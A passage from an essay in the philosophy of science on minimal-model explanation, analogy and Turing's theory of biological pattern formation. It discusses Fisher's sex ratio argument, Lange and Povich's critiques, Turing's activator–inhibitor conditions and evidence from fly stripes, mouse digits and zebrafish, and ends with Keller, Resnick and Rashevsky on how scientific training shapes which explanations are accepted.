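Batterman and Rice's other example is Ronald Fisher's 1930 explanation of the sex ratio. In many species about half the offspring are male, although the species differ greatly in how they mate and raise their young. Suppose a generation of 20 males and 80 females produces 160 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so the males average eight offspring each and the females two. Parents with an inherited tendency to have sons will therefore have more grandchildren than average, and the tendency will spread. The advantage shrinks as males become more common and disappears when the sexes are equally common. The same argument works in reverse when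 females are scarce.

The argument depends on what sons and daughters cost to raise. In general, parents end up spending the same total on each sex. If a son costs C_M and a daughter C_F, the proportion of daughters will be:

C_M / (C_M + C_F)

Half the offspring are daughters if sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, and two-thirds are if a son takes twice as much as a daughter. Batterman and Rice say that populations with a 1:1 sex ratio share a feature they call "linear substitution cost", which Povich interprets as sons and daughters requiring the same resources on average.

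Most facts about mating are irrelevant to the argument because it depends only on averages. Suppose there are 100 males and 100 females, and ten of the males father all 200 young. Each of those ten has 20 offspring and the other 90 have none, but males still average two each, the same as females. This shows why it doesn't matter whether males share the females equally. The argument doesn't involve renormalisation, though, and Povich notes that Batterman and Rice don't specify what mathematics should replace renormalisation in biology.

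### Do the shared features do the explaining?

In *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, Lange (2015) raised three objections to Batterman and Rice's account. One is that the account doesn't preserve the direction of explanation. If the lattice gas explains how water flows because both belong to the same universality class, then water should explain the lattice gas equally well. But scientists don't explain simple models by appealing to messy fluids. The covering-law account has a similar problem with flagpoles and shadows.

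Lange also argues that the account still explains by common features, like the kind of view it is meant to replace. All members of a universality class approach the same fixed point. If that property explains their behaviour, then the explanation relies on a feature they have in common.

Finally, Lange sees no reason for Batterman and Rice to demand an explanation of why the systems share their features. An explanation of fluid flow that appeals to symmetry isn't defective just because it leaves someone wondering where the symmetry comes from.

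McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain. They want to explain why many different systems show the same pattern, but Lange writes as if they were using a model to explain one particular fluid. In McKenna's view, the lattice gas doesn't explain water, so there is no direction of explanation between them to lose. The explanation of the pattern is the mathematical procedure that puts the lattice gas, water and other fluids in one class.

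This answers the objection about direction but strengthens the charge of collapse. If neither the model nor the water explains the other, it is natural to think that something they share explains the pattern, and locality, conservation and symmetry are the obvious candidates. McKenna accepts that there are common features but denies that citing them explains anything without the mathematics. That is true, but the mathematics doesn't explain the pattern without the features either. On the square grid, where the symmetry is missing, the flow goes wrong.

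In reply to Lange's remaining objection, McKenna argues that without answers to the further questions, we couldn't tell whether the lattice gas behaves like water for a good reason or by coincidence. This is a strong argument for demanding to know whether the details are irrelevant, but a weaker one for demanding to know why fluids share their features, since we can measure whether water has a preferred direction without knowing why it doesn't.

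Povich takes this criticism further with the example of apples, tomatoes and bowling balls, which all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical. We can explain this shared behaviour without finding out why an apple and a bowling ball are both round, and there may be no interesting answer to that question. Povich also warns of a regress, since nearly every explanation, including the Hodgkin–Huxley one, relies on something that itself needs explaining.

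Povich also argues that renormalisation shows only that details are irrelevant, not why. These are different, as the cerebellum illustrates. It contains most of the brain's neurons and seems to be irrelevant to consciousness, but knowing this doesn't tell us why. Povich's argument is less persuasive for the coins and dice, where the calculation shows that the number of faces is irrelevant and also lets us follow that number's influence as it halves in each round.

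Povich's argument about the shared features is stronger. Renormalisation can't explain why liquid crystals have a preferred direction and water doesn't. Liquid crystals often consist of rod-shaped particles that line up, so physicists have to modify the Navier–Stokes equations to describe them. They had to study the particles to find this out. Similarly, only biology can explain why sons and daughters take the same resources to raise in sheep and mule deer but not in bees.

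Povich concludes that minimal models explain because they correctly represent what the phenomenon depends on, and that renormalisation is a way of discovering this. Mechanists should welcome most of this, because it preserves the ontic view, but they would have to accept that some explanatory structures aren't causal. One of Povich's examples is the scaling law that relates an animal's energy use to its mass. An animal 16 times as heavy uses about eight times as much energy, and in one well-known explanation the exponent in this law depends on animals being three-dimensional. We can't intervene to make an animal two-dimensional, but we can still ask what would follow if it were.

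On balance, Povich's reading fits the examples best. The lattice gas explains the form of fluid flow because it has the features on which that form depends. But Batterman and Rice are right that nobody could know this from looking at the model. We are justified in trusting such an obvious caricature only once someone has shown that the other details are irrelevant.

### Can a minimal model teach us about the world?

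Fumagalli is more sceptical, arguing in *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015) that studying a minimal model can't teach us about a real system unless we add information or assumptions about that system. *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* develops the argument with cases from economics and biology.

In this debate, "minimal" often describes models that neither resemble the world nor follow its known regularities. Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model is a well-known candidate. Two kinds of counter sit on a board, and a counter moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Sharply divided neighbourhoods form even when counters stay put if they are only slightly outnumbered. People who believed that only strong prejudice could segregate a city may learn from this that they were wrong.

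But they have learnt something about what is possible. Whether mild preferences actually segregated Chicago depends on facts about Chicago, such as laws, lending and house prices, and the checkerboard contains none of them. Fumagalli's conclusion seems right about such questions. Casini argues in *Not-so-minimal Models* that simple economic models can sometimes explain real phenomena, but only if they are externally valid, meaning that their results carry over to real markets. Establishing external validity also requires information from outside the model.

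Batterman and Rice's account survives this criticism because it includes some of the missing information. We learn little about water from the lattice gas alone, but if we also have evidence that water conserves momentum and has no preferred direction, we can conclude that the shape of its molecules can't determine the form of the flow equations.

### Generality, realism and precision

Even when a simple model explains a phenomenon, it may be a poor guide to other things scientists want to know. In 1966 the ecologist Richard Levins argued that biologists can't build manageable models that are as general, realistic and precise as possible at once. Some modellers give up realism to gain generality and precision. Levins preferred to give up precision, and looked for qualitative results that held across many populations.

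Fisher's model is general and precise, but omits nearly everything about the animals. The eider model includes measured currents and energy use, but applies to only one species of duck. Geologists face the same choice with braided rivers, which split into many shifting channels. Bokulich reports that they use very simple grid models to explain why rivers braid. They use detailed simulations of the water to predict what a particular river will do, but these are so complex that they give little insight into why the pattern appears.

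The philosophers John Matthewson and Michael Weisberg have defended part of Levins's claim, arguing that precision and generality conflict in some cases. "Between 40% and 60% of the young are male" is true of more species than "between 49% and 51% are". But the conflict isn't inevitable. The power of about 0.33 is precise and applies to a vast range of fluids, because physicists chose a quantity that the details of each fluid don't affect. A prediction of the critical temperature would be less general, because that temperature differs from fluid to fluid.

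Levins also proposed a way to find results that don't depend on a model's simplifications. If several models with different assumptions give similar results, the outcome is what he called a "robust theorem". This is useful evidence, but it is weaker than a renormalisation argument because the models may all share the same mistake. For example, if ten models all assume an infinite population, their agreement is little evidence about populations of fifty.

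### From how-possibly to how-actually

Modellers can also abuse the idea that details don't matter. Holme (2021), in *Universality*, accuses supporters of self-organised criticality of doing this. According to this theory, many systems drive themselves to a critical point, as a growing sandpile keeps returning to the slope at which avalanches of all sizes occur. Its supporters applied it to subjects as varied as earthquakes and economics. Holme says they used universality to justify their very simple models, and then to excuse models that didn't fit the data. A good fit is weak evidence for a model if a poor fit would have been excused.

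To get beyond a how-possibly explanation, a modeller therefore needs a reason to think the omitted or distorted details are irrelevant to the explanandum. This reason could be a derivation, as for the lattice gas, or a series of models or experiments that vary those details. It should also be specific enough to identify details that would matter, such as the square grid. The curve that cars, bicycles and pedestrians share doesn't meet this standard on its own.

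The modeller also needs evidence that the target system belongs to the class, beyond the fact that it behaves like the other members. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because we would be saying that water flows like a lattice gas because it belongs to the class of things that do. Physicists can check separately that a fluid has no preferred direction, and biologists can estimate the resources needed to raise a son.

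Finally, the model has to answer what-if questions correctly, preferably ones to which rival explanations give different answers. Fisher's argument does well here. It assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. In some parasitic wasps, however, the young mate where they hatch, so a mother's sons compete mainly with one another and she gains little by having many. In 1967 W. D. Hamilton worked out what should happen if n mothers lay their eggs in the same place. In the simplest version, the proportion of sons is:

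(n − 1) / 2n

The predicted proportion of sons is a quarter for two mothers sharing a host, 45% for ten, and close to Fisher's half for a large number. Biologists later found wasps that produce a higher proportion of sons when more mothers share a host. An account in which the way chromosomes are shared out fixes the sex ratio would not predict this increase.

How much a modeller has to show depends on how specific the explanation is. Bokulich gives the example of tiger bush, the striped vegetation of dry regions such as south-western Niger. The stripes form with many kinds of plants and soils, even where the ground itself has no striped pattern, and several idealised models reproduce them. The models share a general explanation, such as that plants help their close neighbours to get water and deprive more distant ones of it, which is fairly easy to support compared with the much harder task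 of establishing exactly how water moves through the soil in any one place. The same model can therefore give a well-supported explanation of why stripes form at all, but only a possible explanation of how the stripes in a particular place formed.

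## Explanation by mathematical analogy and Turing's theory of biological patterns

Several models of tiger bush use equations much like those Alan Turing published in 1952 to explain how patterns form in embryos. Scientists often borrow equations in this way, and the borrowed equations often produce the right pattern. But shrubs and embryos are made of very different things, so the match may be a coincidence. To judge whether it is, we need to know what we can learn from comparing two systems.

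### What an analogy carries over

The philosopher Mary Hesse gave the best-known account of scientific analogies in her 1960s book *Models and Analogies in Science*. One of her examples compares gas molecules to billiard balls. Both move and collide, and Hesse calls such shared properties the positive analogy. Known differences, such as the balls having colour, make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of properties of the balls that scientists haven't yet looked for in the molecules. It is the most useful part for research because each of those properties suggests something to test.

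Hesse also distinguished material analogies from formal ones. The analogy between sound and light is material because echoes resemble reflections and loudness resembles brightness, and people could notice these resemblances without any theory. A formal analogy holds between two systems that obey equations of the same form though they are made of different things. For example, a weight bouncing on a spring and a current flowing back and forth in a circuit obey the same equation, with the circuit's inductance in place of the weight's mass.

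If a formal analogy holds, anything we derive from the equation is true of both systems. Quadrupling the mass makes the weight bounce half as fast, so quadrupling the inductance makes the current oscillate half as fast. But we have to establish separately that the circuit obeys the equation. For this reason, Hesse thought a merely formal analogy gives little support to predictions about a system whose equations we don't already know.

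In the 1850s James Clerk Maxwell compared the electric force around a charge to an incompressible fluid flowing out of a small source. The fluid spreads over ever larger spheres, with an area of 4πr² at distance r, so its speed falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. The electric force falls in the same way. Maxwell didn't believe the fluid existed, and called it "a collection of imaginary properties". A few years later he built a more elaborate model out of spinning vortices. It implied that electromagnetic waves travel at a speed within 2% of Hippolyte Fizeau's measurement of the speed of light, and Maxwell concluded that light is such a wave. Physicists later dropped the vortices but kept the equations.

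This history fits the view of the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued in 1906 that such comparisons can help physicists make discoveries but don't explain anything. Duhem valued likenesses between the equations of two theories, and thought that mechanical models had led to fewer discoveries than their admirers claimed. But his standard for explanation was severe, since he denied that any physical theory explains. The comparison with the fluid does point to a reason why the electric force weakens with distance as it does, which is that a fixed total spreads over a growing sphere. This is true of the charge as well as the fluid, so it can explain the force even though the fluid is imaginary.

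The philosophers Tarja Knuuttila and Andrea Loettgers have studied why a few equations turn up in so many sciences. They argue that scientists adopt a general idea along with the mathematics, and they call the combination a model template. For example, physicists devised the Ising model for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. Others used it for gases, and John Hopfield adapted it in 1982 to networks of brain cells. In each case, scientists had to think of the new system as many simple units that influence one another. This idea helps scientists see where the equations might apply, but it can also make other explanations harder to notice.

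### How diffusion can make a pattern

In *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis*, Turing (1952) considered chemicals that react with one another while diffusing through a tissue. Diffusion normally evens out concentrations, as when ink spreads through water. Turing showed that it can also turn a uniform tissue into a patterned one.

The usual version has two substances, an activator and an inhibitor. The activator makes more of itself and also more of the inhibitor, which suppresses the activator. In a single sealed cell, the inhibitor limits the activator and both settle at steady levels. In a tissue, the inhibitor may diffuse faster than the activator. Where there happens to be slightly more activator, it builds up into a peak, while much of the inhibitor it produces spreads into the surroundings and prevents other peaks from forming nearby. The next peak can only form further away, so the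 peaks end up evenly spaced, as spots or stripes.

Turing gave an example with two cells, each of which starts with one unit of an activator X and one unit of an inhibitor Y. Reactions produce X at the rate 5X − 6Y + 1 and Y at the rate 6X − 7Y + 1, so nothing changes at first. If chance then raises the first cell to 1.06 units of X and 1.02 of Y, and lowers the second to 0.94 and 0.98, reactions in the first cell add X at a rate of 0.18 and Y at 0.22. The inhibitor diffuses nine times as fast as the activator, so the first cell loses X at only 0.06 but Y at 0.18. It therefore keeps two-thirds of its new activator and less than a fifth of its new inhibitor, and the difference between the cells grows.

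### The two-substance condition

How much faster the inhibitor has to diffuse depends on the reactions. Let u and v be the small amounts by which the activator and inhibitor differ from their uniform levels, and suppose that:

∂u/∂t = u − 2v + ∂²u/∂x²

∂v/∂t = 2u − 3v + D ∂²v/∂x²

The reaction coefficients are 1, −2, 2 and −3. Extra activator increases itself at a rate of 1 and the inhibitor at a rate of 2. Extra inhibitor reduces the activator at a rate of 2 and itself at a rate of 3. D is the inhibitor's diffusion rate divided by the activator's.

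We can test ripples of different lengths, as in the stability analysis of the slime mould. If the crests are 2π/q apart, diffusion flattens the activator ripple at a rate of q² and the inhibitor ripple at a rate of Dq². On the borderline between growing and dying, neither ripple changes, so the inhibitor equation gives v = 2u/(3 + Dq²). Putting this into the activator equation shows that a ripple grows if:

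1 − q² > 4/(3 + Dq²)

For very long ripples, q is close to zero and the condition fails, because 1 is less than 4/3. The inhibitor has too far to diffuse, so it stays in the crest and suppresses it. Very short ripples also fail to grow, because the activator itself diffuses out of the crests. Only ripples of intermediate length can grow. This differs from Keller and Segel's simplified model, in which the longest ripples become unstable first.

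Multiplying out the condition and dividing by q² gives:

D − 3 > 1/q² + Dq²

The right-hand side is smallest when q² = 1/√D, where it equals 2√D. Some ripple can therefore grow only if:

D − 3 > 2√D

For ripples to grow, the inhibitor has to diffuse more than nine times as fast as the activator. When D, the ratio of their diffusion rates, is 9, both sides of the inequality equal 6. When D is 4, the left side is 1 and the right side is 4, so every ripple dies. When D is 16, the left side is 13 and the right side is 8, so ripples between about 7 and 21 units long can grow.

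Just above the threshold, the crests are about 11 units apart, whatever the size of the tissue. Biologists can test the prediction that a strip 55 units long has room for about five stripes and a strip twice as long has room for about ten.

Tyson (2026), in *Revisiting Turing's Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis*, derives the general version of this condition and explains why it is a problem for biology. Modest-sized proteins that drift freely inside cells all diffuse at about the same rate, so the activator would have to be slowed by something unusual, such as binding to the cell's internal skeleton. The factor of nine isn't universal, since the same calculation for a continuous tissue gives a threshold just below two with the coefficients from Turing's two-cell example.

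Tyson also found that Turing's two worked examples of chemical reactions are exactly at their thresholds. In a simulation of the first, a disturbance of 3% faded but one of 4% grew into a lasting pattern. The condition applies only to very small disturbances, so a tissue that fails it may still form a pattern after a larger one.

### "Consequently a falsification"

Turing called the model "a simplification and an idealization, and consequently a falsification", but hoped that it kept the most important features. It treats cells as points or as a continuous material, and leaves out growth and mechanical forces. Much of the mathematics concerns a ring of cells, although Turing knew of no organism to which this theory applied directly. The calculations also assume that the tissue stays nearly uniform, which Turing called a serious assumption.

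Turing used analogies mainly to make the mathematics easier to accept. One compares an embryo to an electrical oscillator, which starts up because circuits always contain small random disturbances. The disturbance affects only the timing of the oscillation, while the circuit determines its frequency. Similarly, chance may determine where the first stripe forms, but the chemistry determines the distance between stripes. Another analogy compares a tissue about to form a pattern to a hanging rod that starts to swing when a mouse climbing it gets high enough. These analogies show that the behaviour is possible, but they are not evidence that an embryo behaves this way.

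Turing invented the reactions. He wrote that naming real substances "would settle the matter finally", but that this was difficult and somewhat outside the spirit of the work. He suggested a few possible cases, including the tentacles of *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal. Tyson notes that Turing's first example gives a spacing of about 660 micrometres and takes 66 hours to form a pattern, compared with about 500 micrometres and about 72 hours for real tentacles. The match is less impressive than it looks, because Turing had to make up the reaction rates and thought real ones could lie almost anywhere in an immense range.

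Turing also pointed out that the number of petals on flowers didn't fit the theory. If petals were simply waves around a ring, their number would depend on the size of the ring, and neighbouring numbers should be about equally common. But five petals are extremely common and seven are rather rare. Turing thought a fuller version of the theory could account for this. In 1952 the theory was therefore a how-possibly explanation, and Turing more or less presented it as one.

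### Fruit-fly stripes

About three hours after a fruit fly lays an egg, the gene *even-skipped* is active in seven evenly spaced stripes across the embryo. The stripes appear before those of *wingless* and *engrailed*, and they look like a textbook Turing pattern. In an interview with Sridhar (2025), *Revisiting Newman & Frisch 1979*, the biologist Stuart Newman recalls that the theorist Stuart Kauffman was trying out Turing-type models of the fruit-fly embryo around 1970.

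Around 1990, geneticists found that the embryo makes its stripes in a very different way. A stretch of about 480 DNA letters near *even-skipped* controls the second stripe. When researchers attached this stretch to an unrelated gene, that gene became active only where the second stripe forms. The proteins Bicoid and Hunchback can switch *even-skipped* on across the front part of the embryo, but Giant sets the stripe's front edge and Krüppel its back edge. Without Giant the stripe spreads forwards, and without Krüppel it spreads backwards. Other stretches of DNA respond to other combinations of proteins and produce the remaining stripes, singly or in pairs.

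The spacing is therefore even because evolution has tuned several separate switches, and no single process has a matching wavelength. The embryo also isn't uniform to begin with, because the mother places the instructions for making Bicoid at the front end of the egg. The biologist Michael Akam titled his 1989 commentary on these findings *Making stripes inelegantly*.

Chemicals do react and diffuse in the fly embryo. Bicoid, for example, spreads from the front, and its concentration falls towards the back. But the claim that the stripes come from an instability in a uniform tissue turned out to be wrong. In The New York Review of Books, Lewontin called Turing's model correct "in its simple outline form" but wrote that modern developmental genetics owes nothing to it. Calling the outline correct is too generous for these stripes, because the instability was the original part of it.

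### Digits

The fly's stripes are a good example of what the biologist Lewis Wolpert called positional information. In his theory, from the late 1960s, a substance is concentrated at one end of a tissue and becomes scarcer towards the other. Each cell detects the local concentration, which depends on the cell's position, and develops accordingly.

Wolpert and many others applied this idea to the limb, where it explains why a thumb differs from a little finger. Experiments also supported it. When researchers moved tissue from the rear edge of a chick's wing bud to the front edge, the wing grew an extra set of digits in mirror image, as expected if the tissue were the source of a graded signal.

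In 1979 Newman and Harry Frisch proposed a Turing-type model instead, in which all digits start out basically the same, like the crests of a wave, and become different later. The model reproduced the sequence of bones in a chick's wing, which has one bone in the upper part, then two, then three digits. Newman told Sridhar that in 1983 George Oster, James Murray and Albert Harris published a model with the same mathematics in which tissue compression, rather than reacting chemicals, produced the pattern. The two models are formally analogous, so no one could tell from the bone pattern alone which was right.

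Stronger evidence came from mutant mice. Cooper (2015), in *Self-organization in the limb*, describes experiments from 2012 in which Rushikesh Sheth and colleagues took mice lacking the gene *Gli3* and removed more and more of the *Hox* genes active in the outer part of the limb. The more *Hox* genes they removed, the more digits formed and the thinner the digits were. *Periodic pattern formation during embryonic development* adds that such mutants have less space between their digits and that some digits fork. We would expect these changes if the genes alter the wavelength of a repeating pattern. If each digit had its own concentration threshold, we would need a separate explanation for every extra digit.

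*Digit patterning is controlled by a Bmp-Sox9-Wnt Turing network* (Raspopovic, Marcon and colleagues, 2014) then identified molecules that could form the pattern. The protein Sox9 marks the cells that will become digits. According to Cooper, the team looked for signals whose activity rose and fell in step with Sox9 or in opposition to it, and tested possible networks connecting them. In the best-fitting network, the signal Bmp switches Sox9 on and the signal Wnt switches it off, while Sox9 suppresses both Wnt and the production of Bmp. A separate signal from the edge of the limb, Fgf, works with the *Hox* genes to line up the stripes and set their thickness. Without Fgf, the model produces meandering lines.

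Researchers can also use the network to answer what-if questions. When the team placed beads soaked in Bmp among cultured limb cells, nearby cells made more Sox9. Beads soaked in Wnt reduced Sox9 nearby and increased it further away. *LimbNET*, which describes a simulation platform for limb development, reports that a new implementation of the 2014 model reproduces both results.

Researchers can also disrupt the pattern and watch whether it recovers. In *WNT signaling coordinately controls mouse limb bud outgrowth*, Malkmus, Morabito and colleagues (2025) injected pregnant mice with a drug that briefly stops cells from releasing Wnt. When they injected it about ten and a half days into development, Sox9 spread across the outer limb and no gaps between digits appeared. Wnt signalling returned within a day, and a regular pattern then formed at roughly the normal spacing. But the limb was smaller,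 because its cells had divided less. Of 31 treated forelimbs, 52% had three digits and 39% had four.

A day later in development, the same treatment produced temporary forks and thin extra stripes of Sox9, but 18 of 19 forelimbs still developed five digits. These recoveries fit a pattern that organises itself. The loss of digits is weaker evidence, because the drug also reduced other signals that limbs need, including the one that many supporters of positional information had proposed as the graded substance.

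The spacing raises another difficulty. In the 2014 model, as Cooper describes it, *Hox* and Fgf activity adjust the thickness of the digits so that a smaller limb still has five. In the drug-treated mice, however, smaller limbs had fewer digits. Malkmus and colleagues point out that *Hox* activity recovered along with Wnt, which would explain the normal spacing, but they offer this explanation after seeing the result. It would be more convincing if someone measured *Hox* and Fgf activity in a limb and predicted the number of digits in advance.

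The 2014 team also had not measured how fast the signals diffuse. Cooper notes that they assumed, from work on other tissues, that Bmp diffuses faster than Wnt. Muzatko, Daga and Hiscock (2026), in *Fundamental limits on symmetry breaking by Turing-like activator-inhibitor mechanisms*, found that this difference may not matter. When they added the molecules that carry each signal inside the cell to a Wnt–Bmp model, a pattern could form even if Wnt and Bmp spread equally far, as long as Wnt strengthened its own signal enough. They also proved that further detail inside the cell would not change this result. In this case, therefore, the inhibitor only seemed to need to spread faster because earlier models were too simple. In another circuit, which pairs Wnt with an inhibitor called DKK, the two substances do have to spread over different distances.

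Researchers also disagree about which molecules are involved. Badugu, Kraemer and colleagues (2013) proposed a Turing model of digit formation based on how Bmp binds to its receptor, with no role for Wnt. The evidence that digits form by some self-organising process is now much stronger than the evidence for any one network.

Muzatko and colleagues regard hair follicles, fingerprints and the joints within digits as clearer cases, because a molecular pattern appears in them before the tissue changes shape or the cells crowd together. For joints, researchers have also interfered with diffusion directly. *A dot-stripe Turing model of joint patterning in the tetrapod limb* reports that blocking signals from the base of a digit with a foil barrier changes where the later joints form.

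Explaining how the limb forms still requires positional information. A repeating wave explains why there are several evenly spaced digits, but not why the thumb is at one end, so Wolpert and Newman were partly answering different questions. Even the 2014 model requires signals from particular places to turn its irregular lines into digits.

### Zebrafish

According to *Spiral Slime* (Stewart, 2000), the first convincing support for Turing's theory in a living animal came from fish. In 1995 Shigeru Kondo and Rihito Asai watched angelfish grow over several months. A mammal's markings enlarge with its skin, but the angelfish gained stripes as old ones split in two. A simulation with equations much like Turing's reproduced this rearrangement. A pattern with a fixed wavelength would be expected to add stripes as the tissue grows, but Kondo and Asai had not identified any of the substances involved.

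Biologists then turned to the zebrafish, which is easier to study in the laboratory. Its dark stripes contain black pigment cells, and the pale stripes between them contain yellow and silvery ones. In 2007 Kondo's group used a laser to destroy pigment cells in patches of skin. Stripes grew back, but their arrangement depended on which area the team had cleared, so the skin doesn't seem to contain a fixed plan for each stripe.

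In 2009 the group used the laser to find out how the cells affect one another. Black and yellow cells harm each other at close range, but black cells survive better when there are yellow cells further away, in the neighbouring stripes. These effects have the form Turing's theory requires. A black region favours black cells within itself and, because it excludes yellow cells, makes it harder for black cells to survive at a distance.

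Much of this happens without freely diffusing chemicals. In a culture dish, a yellow cell touches a black one with a thin extension, the voltage across the black cell's membrane changes, and the black cell moves away. Black cells also have long extensions that can reach the yellow cells of the next stripe. The length of these extensions seems to serve part of the function that an inhibitor's diffusion serves in Turing's equations.

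For zebrafish, Turing's description of the parts is therefore at least largely wrong, but his description of how they affect one another is close to right. Zebrafish patterns still fit the idea that a region encourages its own kind nearby and discourages it further away, an idea Knuuttila and Loettgers would call part of the template. The review *Color patterns as a model for connecting developmental mechanisms to phenotypic evolution* treats diffusing molecules and interactions between cells as two ways for a pattern to organise itself.

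The direction of the stripes needs a further explanation. The silvery cells first reach the skin along a sheet of tissue that runs down the middle of the fish's side. In mutants without this sheet, the stripes have roughly their normal width but wander in a maze-like pattern. Again, a local cue sets the arrangement and the interactions set the spacing.

Generalising from zebrafish to tigers and leopards would be risky. *Colour pattern studies* counts only three kinds of organism in which biologists have closely examined a Turing mechanism for colour patterns: zebrafish and their relatives, monkeyflowers, and the domestic cat.

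### Interfering with the stripes

The fly's seven stripes look at least as much like a Turing pattern as the digits of a mouse's paw do. Experiments distinguished the two by testing whether the stripes depend on one another. In a Turing pattern, each stripe helps determine where its neighbours can form. If a stripe is removed, the others should rearrange or a new one should fill the gap, and a change to the underlying process should alter the spacing everywhere. In the fly, however, geneticists could move the edge of one stripe by removing one protein, and produce a single stripe with a single piece of DNA. In zebrafish, clearing a patch changed the pattern that returned, and in mice, removing *Hox* genes altered the spacing of the whole set of digits.

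Such experiments can show that a pattern organises itself without identifying the substances involved. Turing's remark that naming the substances would settle the matter was only partly right. The zebrafish pattern has a well-supported Turing-type explanation, although contacts between cells replace much of the diffusion. In the fly, naming the proteins did settle the matter, against Turing's theory, because biologists also learned how each protein affects each stripe. For digits, biologists have plausible molecules and good evidence about their effects, but have not yet measured how far the signals spread in the limb.

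This also affects the mapping requirement. For a model to explain why zebrafish have evenly spaced stripes, its terms must correspond to real influences between regions of skin, including how far those influences reach, but they need not correspond to particular molecules. Predicting what a mutation will do to a zebrafish, however, requires knowing about the cells and their extensions, and someone relying on Turing's equations alone would look for the wrong thing.

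## How training shapes which explanations scientists accept

After Keller and Segel published their model in 1970, biologists had two possible explanations for how slime-mould cells start to gather: special founder cells start the process, or a uniform population becomes unstable. Resnick recounts in *Learning About Life* (1994) that most researchers went on assuming for about a decade that founder cells were necessary. They did not begin to accept that identical cells could start the process until the early 1980s, after further work by Cohen and Hagan. In 1985, Keller wrote that biologists had embraced founder cells so enthusiastically that the question seemed "in some sense foreclosed".

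Some of this delay is easy to understand, because the 1970 model left out the pulses that biologists could see under their microscopes, and the early evidence fitted both explanations. The question also stayed open for longer than the story suggests. In 1988, *Pacemakers in aggregation fields of Dictyostelium discoideum* still asked whether a single cell could set the rhythm. Resnick also relied on Keller's account of the resistance, and Keller was describing the resistance to her own model.

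Still, Keller came to think that modellers and biologists disagreed about what an explanation should do, as well as about slime moulds.

### Keller's epistemological cultures

Keller developed this idea in *Making Sense of Life* (2002). In The New York Review of Books, Lewontin summarises it as the claim that each scientific community has its own "epistemological culture", meaning agreed standards for what counts as a sufficient understanding. For example, a physicist who has worked out when an even layer of amoebae becomes unstable may feel that the main question is answered, while a biologist may feel that the work has hardly begun, because nobody has identified which molecules change or which genes change them.

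Keller had belonged to both communities. The philosopher David Hull, reviewing the book for American Scientist (2002), reports that as a young theoretical physicist Keller absorbed the idea that pure physics is a matter of pure thought. She then became a mathematical biologist and, in an interview for Tollefson's *Biologist interested in ways of looking at culture, science* (2002), recalled seeing a rift in the late 1960s between modellers and experimental biologists. She thought each side needed the other.

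Lewontin objects that the idea of epistemological cultures leaves out the purpose of a theory, which scientists have to decide before they ask whether it explains enough. Population geneticists already know how genes mutate and spread, and they use equations to calculate the combined result. Someone who models an embryo as a network of imaginary switches is trying to understand a process whose details are still unknown. Scientists doing these two kinds of work could have had the same teachers and still judge a theory differently, because they need it for different purposes.

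### Looking for a leader

Resnick, who worked at the MIT Media Laboratory, instead attributed the popularity of founder cells to a general habit, the "centralized mindset", which he found in scientists and non-scientists alike. People who see a pattern tend to assume that it comes from a leader, like the bird at the front of a flock, or from a seed, like the grain of sand in a pearl. Everyday life encourages the habit because some patterns do have a planner, as when farmers plant corn in rows or choreographers plan ballets.

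Resnick and a high-school student named Callie built a simulation of termites with no leader. They scattered 2,000 wood chips over a grid and released 1,000 termites. A termite without a chip picked up any chip it bumped into, and a termite carrying a chip put it down when it bumped into another chip. Resnick and Callie doubted that the termites would gather the chips into piles, because they could also take chips away from piles. But after 2,000 steps there were about 100 piles, with an average of 15 chips each, and after 20,000 steps there were 34 piles, with an average of 44. The number of piles can only fall, because termites only drop chips next to other chips and so can't restart a pile once they have removed its last chip.

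Resnick had designed the software for studying leaderless systems, and his doubts suggest that the habit of assuming a leader is hard to break. But if everyone has this habit, we still need to explain why Keller and Segel escaped it. They knew that heated fluids form patterns without a leader, so training may matter because it gives people counterexamples. Callie's experience fits this explanation, though she is only one student. When Resnick suggested telling the termites where to put the piles, she quickly rejected the idea.

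Single-cause explanations are also sometimes right. One of Resnick's examples is the belief that waves of meteors caused periodic mass extinctions. The periodic waves remain doubtful, but most geologists now accept that an asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs. The physicist Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed this in 1980, so training in physics doesn't reliably steer people away from single-cause explanations.

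### Rashevsky's droplets

Biologists had already encountered a physicist's idealised models of cells in the 1930s. Nicolas Rashevsky, a theoretical physicist from Ukraine, was studying tiny suspended droplets at the Westinghouse electrical company when he noticed that they grow and split much as cells do. *Nicolas Rashevsky's Mathematical Biophysics* (Abraham, 2004) repeats a story that Rashevsky told a student. At a social occasion, Rashevsky asked a biologist whether cells divide the way droplets do. The biologist replied that nobody knew, and that nobody could know, because this was biology.

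Rashevsky's simplest cell is a round droplet of radius r, in a liquid that contains food at a concentration n₀. Food enters through the surface, and the droplet uses it up throughout its volume. If the concentration inside is n, the rates are:

food entering = 4πr²h(n₀ − n)

food used = (4/3)πr³qn

Here h measures how easily food gets in, and q how quickly the droplet uses it. When the two rates are equal, the concentration inside is:

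n = n₀ / (1 + qr/3h)

A droplet with a radius of 3h/q therefore has half the outside concentration, and one with twice that radius has a third, because volume increases faster than surface area. Rashevsky combined equations of this kind with surface tension to work out the size at which a growing droplet would split.

Biologists didn't object to the physical picture. Ralph Lillie, a physiologist who studied the eggs of sea urchins and starfish, also compared the cell to a suspended drop of oil and thought division depended on surface tension. But he then tested the idea by putting eggs in dilute seawater, cyanide and salt solutions and recording how many burst. Rashevsky did little or no laboratory work, and his papers on cell division weren't about any particular cell.

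His theory of nerves had the same weakness. In 1933 he proposed that a current changes the amounts of two substances in a nerve, one exciting and one inhibiting, and that the nerve fires when their ratio passes a threshold. According to Abraham, the physiologist Bernard Katz saw little fundamental difference between this and a 1936 theory by A. V. Hill, except that Hill had tested his predictions extensively. Hill had studied mathematics at Cambridge before turning to physiology, so mathematical training did not prevent a scientist's work from being accepted.

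The detailed criticisms were mostly about evidence. At a meeting in 1936, the physiologist Harry Grundfest pointed out that a supposed constant in Rashevsky's formula for the speed of a nerve impulse varied with the stimulus and the experimental set-up. The Danish biochemist Kaj Linderstrøm-Lang, who assessed the work for the Rockefeller Foundation, complained that the calculations kept reaching points where several next steps were possible, and that Rashevsky seemed to choose among them more and more for mathematical simplicity.

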